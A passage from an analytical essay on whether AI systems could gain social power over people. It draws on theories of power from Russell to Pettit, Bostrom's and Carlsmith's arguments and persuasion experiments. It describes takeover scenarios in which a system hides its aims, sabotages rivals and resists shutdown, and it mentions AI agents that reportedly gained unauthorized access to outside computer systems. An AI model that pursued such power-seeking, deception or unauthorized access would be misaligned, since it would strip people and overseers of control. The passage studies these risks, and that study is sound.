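| 0.7 or more | Never reached | Never reached |

If AI has made Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast, the loop is past the threshold when β is 0.3, just short of it when β is 0.4 and well short when β is 0.5. METR's full range, from 1.3 to 3, spans three of these thresholds. With the same λ, the ratio of λ to β that Erdil and colleagues estimated for computer vision, 1.44, would put the threshold at about 2.3. Whether the loop has passed the threshold therefore becomes an interesting question at roughly a doubling of speed, but answering it requires a better estimate of β.

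A rising pace at Anthropic wouldn't settle the question either, because the company keeps buying chips and hiring people, and both can raise its pace even if the feedback loop alone is still too weak. METR's assessment is therefore weaker evidence against Naam than it first looks, because METR measured how fast AI is improving, while Naam asked how strongly that improvement feeds back into further improvement. The assessment still counts against him somewhat, because AI's contribution seems to have gone from minor to dominant within about a year. That is hard to reconcile with feedback five to ten times too weak, unless the contribution soon levels off.

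METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR also says the speed-up may be growing, but a line whose slope doubled in October 2025 and has not changed since fits the published scores about as well.

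Forecasts of what comes next differ widely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He now says he was seriously wrong, and METR's report has substantially raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build it within the next year at about one in three. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated from Anthropic's own automation figures and projected nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. Kwa's simple forecasting model, from February 2026, had put 99% automation in about 2032. Todd's projection assumes that a trend that began less than a year ago will continue through the hardest parts of the job, where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial failed. Kwa made his forecast before most of the acceleration that METR found.

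## What social power is and when a machine holds it

If Todd's projection came true, machines would do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. People would still own the company, pay for the electricity and be able to switch the machines off. Whether the machines would hold any power depends on what power is and what it takes to hold it.

### From intended effects to changed behaviour

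In *Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects". He thought amounts of power were hard to compare. If two artists both want to paint well and get rich, and one paints well while the other gets rich, there is no way to tell which has more power.

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will "despite resistance", whatever gives them that ability. Authority is narrower, because it exists only where people are likely to obey commands. A bank with a monopoly may be able to dictate terms to its customers, but for Weber it has no authority over them unless it can also give them orders. A machine could therefore have a lot of power without having authority over anyone.

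The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), tried to make the idea measurable. If he stood on a street corner and commanded all drivers to keep to the right, they would do so, but only because they were going to anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn where most cars go straight on does have power over the drivers. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The amount is

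M = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the probability that B does it if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl leaves the chance at 1%, so M is zero. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98.

The same calculation works when A is a computer program. Suppose loan officers refuse 40% of borderline applicants when they work alone, and 85% of similar applicants when a program advises refusal. The program's M is 0.45. Another program might predict much more accurately who will repay, but if the officers ignore it, its M is zero.

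Dahl limited his definition to relations among people because these gave him enough to study, and he accepted that people ordinarily use the word "power" more widely. His limit is therefore not an argument against applying the measure to machines.

Values of M can't be added up to give a total amount of power. Dahl could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the local police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He saw no valid way to combine the number of people, the kind of behaviour and the change in probability into one scale. Software makes this problem worse. If a recommendation raises the chance of watching a video by 0.02 for each of 100 million users, its M is tiny, but two million more people watch the video. The lending program's M is over twenty times as large but affects only a few officers.

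He also warned against assuming that the person who announces a decision holds the power behind it. A company's president may seem to run it because the top officials carry out every policy he announces, but each policy may have first come from the head of the sales department. A machine that drafted a minister's decisions could have power in the same way, if the minister would have decided differently without it.

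### Agendas and desires

People can also have power by keeping a question from coming up. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz say that anyone who creates barriers to the public airing of a conflict, "consciously or unconsciously", has power (quoted in *Lukes on power*, 2010). If a search engine never shows complaints about a local factory, the town council may never discuss the factory, even though nobody has told the councillors what to think.

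The social theorist Steven Lukes went further, asking whether the supreme exercise of power is to secure people's compliance "by controlling their thoughts and desires" (quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension*, 2013). Such power is hard to detect because nobody resists it. Dahl's formula can represent it if p₂ is the chance that people would have acted the same way without the earlier influence. Once their desires have changed, nobody can observe that chance directly, but a company could estimate it by giving randomly chosen users a different selection of videos for a year.

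Luck can also be mistaken for power. *Power and luck* (2012) describes the political philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between "luck", the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness", the increase in that probability when you try. If 63% of users watch a recommended video and 60% would have watched it anyway, the recommendation was decisive for only 3% of users.

### Four sources of power

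The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, traces power in human societies to four sources. William Domhoff, also a sociologist, summarises Mann's definitions in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. The last column of the table gives an example of what a machine might do with each kind of power.

| Source | What it rests on | What a machine might do |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Shared meaning, norms and rituals | Shape what people believe is right |
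| Economic | Producing, distributing and consuming goods | Decide who gets work, credit or supplies |
| Military | Organised physical violence | Decide whom an armed force attacks |
| Political | Making rules and settling disputes in a territory | Make rulings that bind the people who live there |

Mann separates military from political power partly because many states have not controlled all the armed forces on their territory, and because armies sometimes overthrow the governments they officially serve. A program that controlled weapons would not automatically control courts or taxes. But Domhoff adds that people can turn one kind of power into another, as when a rich man buys political influence. Anyone who predicts that machines will hold power should therefore name the source of power the machines would start with and explain how they would gain the others.

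Scientific ability isn't on the list. Mann thinks that science has enormously increased what people can do together but gives scientists very little power over other people, because they put their knowledge at the service of others. His example is nuclear power, where economic, political and military leaders took charge of what scientists had invented. AI systems that made great discoveries could be in the same position as the physicists, unless they also ran the factories and laboratories that put those discoveries to use.

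Mann calls power that involves no commands "diffused". His main example is markets, where people have to adapt to prices that nobody dictated. Thousands of separate pricing programs could push up rents across a city in this way. Machines would have reduced the tenants' options, but no single machine would hold the power.

### Instrument, delegate and holder

A machine is an instrument if a person decides what it does, and the power then belongs to that person. It is a delegate if people have given it decisions to make and can take them back. It is a holder of power if no person or group can withdraw that power.

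In *Power*, Russell imagines an extreme case in which a union of technologists could deprive a rebellious region of food, heat and light, making resistance hopeless. However terrible the machines are, they remain instruments, and "the men in control" hold the power.

A machine to which people delegate decisions comes to hold power when they can no longer take those decisions back in practice, even if they keep the legal right to do so. It can hold that power whatever it is called. Weber observed that rulers often appear formally as the servants or agents of the people they rule, and that this does not disprove that they rule. Similarly, a company can call its software an assistant and still be unable to run without it. A hospital could test its dependence on scheduling software by switching it off for one day a year, which would show more about who is in charge than the contract does.

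A credit-scoring system is an instrument if a loan officer reads the score and then decides, and a delegate if the bank lets it approve loans by itself. Either way, the bank can stop using the system, but applicants can't, and going to another bank won't help them if most lenders rely on the same score. Lenders, the firm that sells the score and lawmakers can all limit or abolish it, though applicants may feel that nobody controls it.

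A recommendation algorithm is a delegate with more freedom. Engineers give it something to increase, such as viewing time, and it selects which of millions of videos each user sees. The company could replace it with another algorithm but not with people, because no staff could rank millions of videos for millions of users. So people may be able to take power away from any particular machine but not from machines in general, which matters if power passes to machines gradually.

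Automated trading shows that a machine can have large effects without holding power, at least under some definitions. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The software had some power by Dahl's measure, because other traders bought and sold shares they would otherwise have left alone. Neither the software nor the firm had any by Russell's definition, because nobody intended the effects. The software was still a delegate, since the staff could stop it and eventually did.

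A military targeting system may not be used the way it is officially described. Suppose the system only proposes targets, and an officer approves 95% of them but would have attacked only 5% of them without it. M is 0.9, so the system has a lot of influence over who gets attacked. The officer could still be deciding, if she checks every proposal and finds most of them sound. But if she also approved most of the false proposals that her superiors had slipped in as a test, she would in effect have delegated the decision to the system. The army could switch the system off, so the system wouldn't be a holder of power. But if switching it off meant losing the war to an enemy that kept its own system running, there would be little difference between the system and a holder.

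Companies already hold power without being human. A company owns property, signs contracts and can outlive its founders, and if many people own its shares, no single person can take its power away. But shareholders can together replace the directors, courts can dissolve the company, and employees can refuse to carry out its orders. A company needs people's cooperation to do anything, but a machine that operated its own equipment would not, so its power could be much harder to withdraw.

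In *Whose Singularity?*, Andrew Davis (2021) argues that companies hold the real power. He says that excitement about the singularity hides the aims of the executives who pay for AI, and that AI helps to establish the business corporation as the ultimate authority over social life. This is a mostly convincing description of who holds power through today's systems. But it doesn't show that machines could never hold power themselves, because Davis assumes from the start that technologies are always extensions of human capabilities. Executives can build a machine entirely for their own purposes and later be unable to take back the decisions they gave it.

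### Whether power requires intentions

Nobody can withdraw a computer worm once it has spread to millions of machines, yet it would be odd to say that the worm rules anybody, because it seems to lack a purpose. Russell's definition of power requires intended effects and Weber's requires a will, so both would exclude the worm. But Dahl explicitly makes his measure of power independent of intentions. If a father's request that his son stay at home and mow the lawn always makes the son go swimming instead, Dahl allows that the father has a curious "negative power" over him.

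In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a way to identify purposes in things that lack a human mind. They treat something as an agent if it represents the world, has goals for how the world should be, and acts on its representations to achieve those goals. They argue that organised groups can meet this standard. For example, three directors might follow a policy of building a factory only if demand is high enough and the company can afford it.

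| | Is demand high enough? | Can the company afford it? | Should it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two conditions and apply their policy, the company builds a factory that two of the three oppose. If they vote only on whether to build, the company rejects a factory that meets both of its own conditions. To stay consistent, the company has to form some judgements that most of its directors disagree with, which is a large part of why List and Pettit regard such groups as agents in their own right.

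List later drew the parallel with AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), since both groups and AI systems can be goal-directed agents that are not human. An obvious difference is that a company contains people who understand its goals and can object to them. This is a reason to worry more about machines, but it doesn't show that machines can't be agents, because List and Pettit's standard concerns what an agent does, not what it is made of.

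Some machines meet the standard only in a weak sense. A recommendation algorithm has a model of its users and adjusts its choices to reach a target, such as longer viewing time. If longer viewing also makes users angrier about politics, then on a strict reading of Russell the viewing time would count as an exercise of power and the anger as a side effect, whereas both would count under Dahl's measure.

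Weber's phrase about resistance suggests a practical test of whether a machine can keep acting when people try to stop it. A worm that spreads through a single software fault stops when people repair the fault. A program that searched for a new fault after every repair would come much closer to carrying out a will despite resistance, and people would have to deal with it as an opponent whether or not it had a mind.

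In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes algorithms as intermediaries that shape how people can deal with one another, and asks what could make such power legitimate. That question matters even if the software has no aims of its own, because a company can govern millions of people through it without intending each effect on each person. For the singularity hypothesis, the machine's aims matter too. Making a company answer for its software is a good remedy only while the company can change what the software does.

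### Domination without interference

Pettit is also the best-known modern theorist of domination, which means holding power over others that they cannot check or revoke. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may always do as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and he has good reason to keep the master in a good mood. Interference can also occur without domination. A tax collector takes people's money, but she does not dominate them if they can change the law and appeal against her decisions.

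Dahl's p₁ is the probability that the slave would obey if the master gave an order, so M can be close to 1 even if the kind master never gives one. A record of what happened on his estate would contain no orders and no obedience, and somebody who relied on it might conclude that he had no power. The same applies to machines. Suppose a system runs a country's electricity, payments and hospitals so well that after fifty years nobody remembers how to run them without it. If it has never refused a request, its record does not show the power it would have if it did.

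Whether this is domination depends on whether the system is an agent. For Pettit, domination is a relation between agents, so a volcano doesn't dominate the people who live below it, even though they are at its mercy. The country is in the position of the slave if the system has goals and can adjust its behaviour to achieve them, but if the system is only a mechanism, the country is dangerously dependent on it without being dominated. People can also use machines to dominate one another long before any machine holds social power itself, for example if an employer can dismiss workers based on a score they can't see or challenge.

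Some critics think Pettit's idea makes domination unavoidable, since enough of anybody's neighbours could always join together and ruin them. Pettit answers that a group that has not yet organised itself is not an agent, so it doesn't dominate anybody. This reply is reasonable for neighbours, who would find it hard to organise, but weaker for a million copies of one program, which might need very little organising to act together.

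A harder objection is that a machine's design might make it incapable of harming people. The machine doesn't dominate people who can inspect and change its design, because they have a check on it. Without that check, they are relying on luck in Barry's sense. Suppose a machine that nobody can overrule sets a city's budget, and the residents get the budget they want in 95 years out of 100, whether or not they object to the first draft. Their luck is 0.95 and their decisiveness is zero. They might reasonably prefer this to an elected council that satisfies them in 70 years out of 100, even though they could vote the council out.

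## Whether greater intelligence brings greater social power

Premises 1 to 4 of the singularity hypothesis concern how capable machines might become. Premise 5 is that greater intelligence would give them greater power over people. Supporters of this premise argue for it mainly by comparing people with other apes and by calculating how far ahead a leading machine could get.

### The comparison with other apes

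In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes our species' dominant position to some abilities that human brains have and other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He expects the fate of people to depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine, though people have the advantage of making the first move. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem".

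Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, shares the worry but calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas engineers can shape the machines they build. The point about mice weakens premise 5 more, because it shows a large difference in intelligence bringing hardly any power.

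The comparison also credits individual brains with things that groups achieved. Carlsmith, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, notes that a single person without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People have had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years. Early hunters may have wiped out some large animals, but they could not have cleared a rainforest in a decade or patrolled a nature reserve. Most of what has changed since then came from accumulated knowledge, larger populations and better organisation. Kremer's comparison of regions separated by rising seas supports this, because people with the same kind of brain ended up with very different technology.

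Still, no amount of schooling would enable chimpanzees to run a nature reserve. Individual intelligence seems to have been necessary for human dominance but far from sufficient, and we cannot calculate from history how much it contributed.

The comparison is therefore a poor argument about one brilliant machine, but a better one about a large population of machines. AI systems learn from human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge people accumulated over millennia. They can also share skills by copying them. Carlsmith points out that non-human agents could form groups and develop technology too.

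### From a short lead to a decisive one

Bostrom argues that some abilities, which he calls cognitive superpowers, would be especially useful to a machine trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on these abilities, lists strategic planning, social manipulation and the ability to increase one's own intelligence among them. A machine wouldn't need all of them at the start. If it were very good at AI research, for example, it could build the social skills it lacked.

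Such a machine would still have rivals, so Bostrom's argument also depends on the machine getting far enough ahead of them. He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one party dominate the world. A party that used this advantage could form what he calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

If progress is fast, a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability. For example, a project six months ahead of the next could be far more capable, even if both improve at the same exponential rate.

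| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 4-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold |

If the doubling time stays constant, so does the ratio between the two projects. In an intelligence explosion the doubling times shrink, so the same six-month lead produces a larger and larger ratio. This is why the speed of growth matters so much to Bostrom's argument about power.

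The calculation assumes that the second project can't copy or steal the leader's work and that neither project is close to a limit on further improvement. If the leader stopped improving, the second project would catch up six months later, so the leader would have to turn its advantage into something more lasting before then.

A 64-fold lead in capability also may not bring a 64-fold lead in power. A chess player 64 times as strong as her opponent, on the scale behind Elo ratings, has 64-to-one odds of winning, but only if both start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who gives up her queen before the game can lose to a good club player. A new machine might start with no money, weapons or legal rights and face opponents who have all three.

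The early nuclear age is a useful test of whether a technological lead brings domination. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not come to dominate the world, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because it didn't try to use them for that purpose. Nobody knows whether it would have succeeded. A long lead in a decisive technology can therefore pass without its owner taking over, but the case is little evidence of what would happen if the owner were determined to do so.

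### What intelligence can't supply by itself

The most intelligent people seldom rule. Prime ministers are rarely the best mathematicians in the country, and most generals could not have designed the weapons they command. This is fair evidence that intelligence is not the main difference between rulers and everyone else, but it is weaker evidence about how much power intelligent machines would have, because the differences between people are small compared with the gap Bostrom has in mind between people and machines. Many brilliant people would also rather do mathematics than govern.

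A better objection is that most social power consists of other people's cooperation. A minister's decisions take effect because officials carry them out, a landlord's claim to rent is worth something because courts enforce it, and a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Intelligence can help somebody win an office, buy property or hold a coalition together, but it can't replace any of these.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts a similar idea into a formula:

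competence = (I × K × C) + (K × C) + C

I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions an agent has the permission, tools and access to carry out. Each runs from 0 to 1. The scores in the table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Agent | I | K | C | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent machine with little access | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
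| Ordinary official with wide authority | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.32 |
| Superintelligent machine with the official's authority | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The official has more than six times the impact of the isolated machine. Replacing the official with a superintelligence adds only about a fifth.

The formula illustrates the objection but is not evidence for it, because Luuk put C in every term. It also treats C as given at any one moment, while the dispute is largely about whether intelligence can increase C. For example, a machine could use its intelligence to gain control by persuading an employee to reveal a password. Luuk allows for this and asks how quickly a machine could do it.

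He explores the question with simulated agents that test ideas one at a time. A more intelligent agent picks the best available idea more often, but each test takes just as long. An ordinary agent deliberately picks the best idea a tenth of the time and otherwise chooses at random, so even a perfect agent can be at most ten times as fast. In a simulated digital environment, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. When some steps required slow authorization, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because it wasted little time on bad ideas and so spent a larger share of its time waiting for authorization.

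The tenfold limit comes from the way Luuk defines intelligence, and his machines can't persuade anyone to skip a check. But the result about authorization is an instance of Amdahl's law and doesn't depend on the details. Required approvals slow down a fast machine more than a slow one, provided it can't bypass them. Luuk accepts that this protection is weaker where a machine can test its ideas entirely on computers.

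Power is also relative, so if both sides in a lawsuit get the same excellent AI lawyer, neither gains much. Carlsmith makes the same point about hacking. Success depends on the defences of the time, and AI may have strengthened those too. A machine could therefore be far better than any human hacker today and still fail to break into important systems.

Gains that many rivals share may therefore do little to change the balance of power among them, but could still greatly change the balance between machines and people. Carlsmith observes that no single person or government rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in how it is run. Competition among machines protects people only if people can direct enough of the machines or have something the machines need.

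### Whether a machine would want power

Even if intelligence gave a machine the capacity for power, the machine would still have to use it. Bostrom's argument that it might do so against people's wishes rests on two further claims.

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is morally right and then want to do it. Carlsmith replies that a machine programmed to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, and wouldn't begin to see that it ought to win. Thorstad mentions that greater intelligence might improve moral reasoning, but only a machine that already cared about morality would act on the improvement.

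Another objection is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. Carlsmith credits Chalmers with observing that intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. Engineers try hard to give machines helpful goals rather than picking goals at random. If the thesis is true, intelligent machines aren't guaranteed to be good, but that is no reason to expect them to be bad.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom, building on work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if somebody switches it off. Power over people could also help a machine achieve its goal, whatever that goal is.

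Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at simulated hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the entrances with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Since neither team was rewarded for controlling objects, this is good evidence that AI systems can learn to pursue useful resources without anyone intending it. It is only slight evidence about power over people, because the game had no people in it and nobody trained the players to leave the ramps alone.

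The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligent agents need not be conquerors, and gives women as a counterexample. Carlsmith answers that how much power people seek depends on how hard it is to get. Most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If machines are similar, one that seeks little power while it is hard to get might seek more once it is easy to get.

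AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun have argued that human ambition comes from our evolutionary history, which machines don't share. This is a good reply to the claim that machines will seek power because people do, but the instrumental argument depends on the usefulness of power, not on human nature. The objection is stronger when applied to training, because engineers can penalize the pursuit of power, which evolution often rewarded, and may succeed in building machines that don't seek it.

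A machine could therefore be able to take power and never try to. Its goals might be easy to achieve without power, or the risk of failure might outweigh the gain. Its training might also have taught it never to consider such plans. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly favours one town during storms. It has a bad goal and does harm, but it doesn't hack into other computers to serve that town better or try to stop engineers from correcting it. He accepts that such systems are possible, but doubts that they would be easy to train if they also planned well and understood how power could help them. They would have to keep overlooking their most effective plans.

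### Carlsmith's argument without an explosion

The route to domination that Bostrom describes needs rapid growth, but Carlsmith's argument does not. He considers machines that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These machines also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. He assumes neither an intelligence explosion nor a single machine that gets ahead of all the others.

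| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such machines become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Machines that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
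| Together they permanently disempower nearly everybody | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. In 2022 he raised his 2021 estimate of the risk from about 5% to above 10%. He cautions readers against relying heavily on these numbers, and found that less or more pessimistic inputs could move the 2021 estimate anywhere from about 1% to 40%.

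Carlsmith's argument links intelligence to power in its first and fifth premises. The first covers only machines that excel at tasks which already bring power. On the fifth, he thinks it more likely than not that people would keep or regain control, even after a trillion dollars of damage.

Thorstad welcomes arguments that drop the explosion premise, but says they face three hurdles. The first is that slower progress makes it harder for machines to form a singleton, since rivals have more time to compete and people have more time to react. Carlsmith answers that a singleton isn't necessary, because people could lose power to many machines at once, none of which ruled the others. Slower progress would still give people more time, and Carlsmith agrees that they might use it to correct early failures. He is less hopeful than Thorstad because people have known about the greenhouse effect since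 the 1890s and still haven't solved climate change.

The second hurdle is showing that machines without Bostrom's superpowers could cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith lists more ordinary means, including hacking, money, automated factories, hired labour and political influence. Thorstad wants a much more detailed account of how these could cause a catastrophe, and points out that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

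The nuclear comparison is less relevant than it seems, because machines could disempower people without killing them. They might gain power mainly by selling goods and services that people wanted. But Thorstad's objection mostly stands, because Carlsmith's catastrophe also has to be permanent, and his list of means doesn't explain why people could never recover. Carlsmith himself calls the step from seeking power to keeping it "non-trivial".

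The third hurdle is urgency. If the danger is decades away, today's research may not apply to future machines, and later generations will be richer and better informed. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that his readers or their children could expect to see whether he was right, but he says that his main arguments don't depend on the date. Thorstad's reason for waiting is weaker now than when he published it in 2024, because Anthropic already uses its models to help build their successors, which makes research on current systems more likely to apply to the next ones.

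### Evidence from persuasion

Most of these arguments are about machines that don't exist yet, but researchers can already measure some kinds of influence. The best evidence is about influence on people's beliefs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing several leading AI models with human persuaders, who together tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations.

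In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. They were not told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's additional shift |
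|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

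The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. This limited version made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

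These are close to measurements of power in Dahl's sense, because they compare what people think with and without the persuader's influence. They support premise 5 less directly, because the machines' advantage came from their ability to produce a lot of relevant text quickly. That ability is only one part of intelligence, and a superintelligence that wrote at human speed might not have the same advantage.

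The effect also faded among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4 for the human persuaders. Repeated conversations might maintain or strengthen the effect, but the study did not test this. The participants were volunteers in paid online surveys, talking to strangers for a median of 14 minutes. Voters might not give a campaign's chatbot that much attention, and a friend or a trusted doctor might be more persuasive.

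The number of people an AI can reach could matter more than how persuasive it is. A debater can hold only a few good conversations an hour, but a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages often differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. An AI no more persuasive than an average canvasser could therefore have more influence than the world's best debater, if it could reach enough people willing to talk to it.

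In every experiment, though, people decided what the AI should argue for, and the researchers told it how. The AI was a tool, and making a tool more persuasive gives more power to its user. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that this could favour rich companies, campaigns and governments, though cheap AI could also help small charities compete with them. Even if everybody had equal access, the companies that build the models could gain because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

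### Money and public office

The fourth experiment comes closer to economic power because it involved real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the control group, the AI raised average donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI influenced donations without controlling any money itself, and people may be more careful with £1,000 than with £1.

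In the wider economic evidence, too, people gain power through machines. Capital's share of American income has risen, and that income goes to the owners of machines. Anthropic lets Claude lead some of its research, but the company can still take that work back. Better models have made their owners more productive, but the models do not yet have property or a secure position of their own.

Political power in Mann's sense means making rules and settling disputes, and the persuasion experiments measured neither. A change of opinion may not change a vote, and a politician who wins with messages written by a chatbot still holds the office. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. This could shift power between parties or countries long before any machine makes rules.

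AI agents also gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems in 2026. They turned technical skill into access, the step that Luuk's formula leaves open. But a stolen password stops working once somebody changes it. Office-holders and property owners have officials and courts to help them keep their power. To keep power, a machine would need similar support, or enough equipment of its own to do without it.

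## Ways machines could come to hold social power

A machine that seized power would have to keep it without the officials and courts that support human rulers. Writers on AI risk also describe two less dramatic possibilities, in which people hand over decisions a few at a time until they can no longer take them back, or a small group uses obedient machines to rule everybody else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with all of these scenarios because they expect AI to spread slowly and people to stay in control of it.

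### Seizure by one system

In the oldest scenario, one AI system goes through an intelligence explosion and takes over. For this to happen, the system must improve too fast for people to react, and it must be so far ahead that no rival system can help them resist. Its goals must be hostile to people or leave them out. It must also be able to act in the physical world, since people could otherwise cut off its electricity.

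The physical requirement may be the hardest to meet. A data centre needs power, cooling and spare parts, and the factories that make its chips depend on thousands of suppliers. If a system drove away the people who do this work, it would soon stop running, unless robots had already replaced them. A software explosion might take months, but building enough robots would probably take years.

Supporters of the scenario can answer that human rulers also rely on other people to repair their power stations. A system could pay people to work for it, threaten them, or deceive them about whom they were working for. This is plausible, but the system would still depend on cooperation that people could withdraw.

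The system could instead hide its aims and wait while companies built robots for ordinary commercial reasons. But if its nearest rival were six months behind, a five-year wait would give the rival time to catch up, unless the system secretly sabotaged it. An intelligence explosion would therefore be more dangerous in a world already full of robots than it would be today.

The AI agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026 showed that machines can gain access nobody gave them. This happened without an intelligence explosion, but people could still switch off the computers the agents ran on.

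### Gradual transfer

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) contrasts sudden takeovers with newer scenarios in which people lose influence in small steps. The best known is "gradual disempowerment", which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without people's work, taxes and consent. If machines made these less necessary, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. This wouldn't require a sudden jump in machines' abilities or a machine that wants power.

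Machines could begin to gain power in the economy before they can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first have to compete with people who work with AI assistants. Suppose an assistant lets a reporter write ten times as many articles, each a little more sensational than she would have written alone. Other newspapers would have to do the same or lose readers, even if no reporter wanted the news to become more sensational. If machines later took over the jobs and then management, people would lose their wages and their say in what the economy produces.

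Until now, a culture could not survive for long if it stopped its members from being productive. If machines did all the work, a group could adopt an ideology that was terrible for its members and still stay rich. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly critical of the gradual disempowerment argument but accepts this part of it. Machines would also produce most of the articles, films and songs, so more of the ideas that people encountered would come from machines.

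A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. Suppose half of all workers go on strike. If taxes on work supply 80% of the government's revenue, it loses 40% of its income. If they supply only 5%, because the government mostly taxes AI companies, it loses 2.5% and can wait for the strikers to give up. Soldiers and officials who refuse orders would also have less influence once machines could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise.

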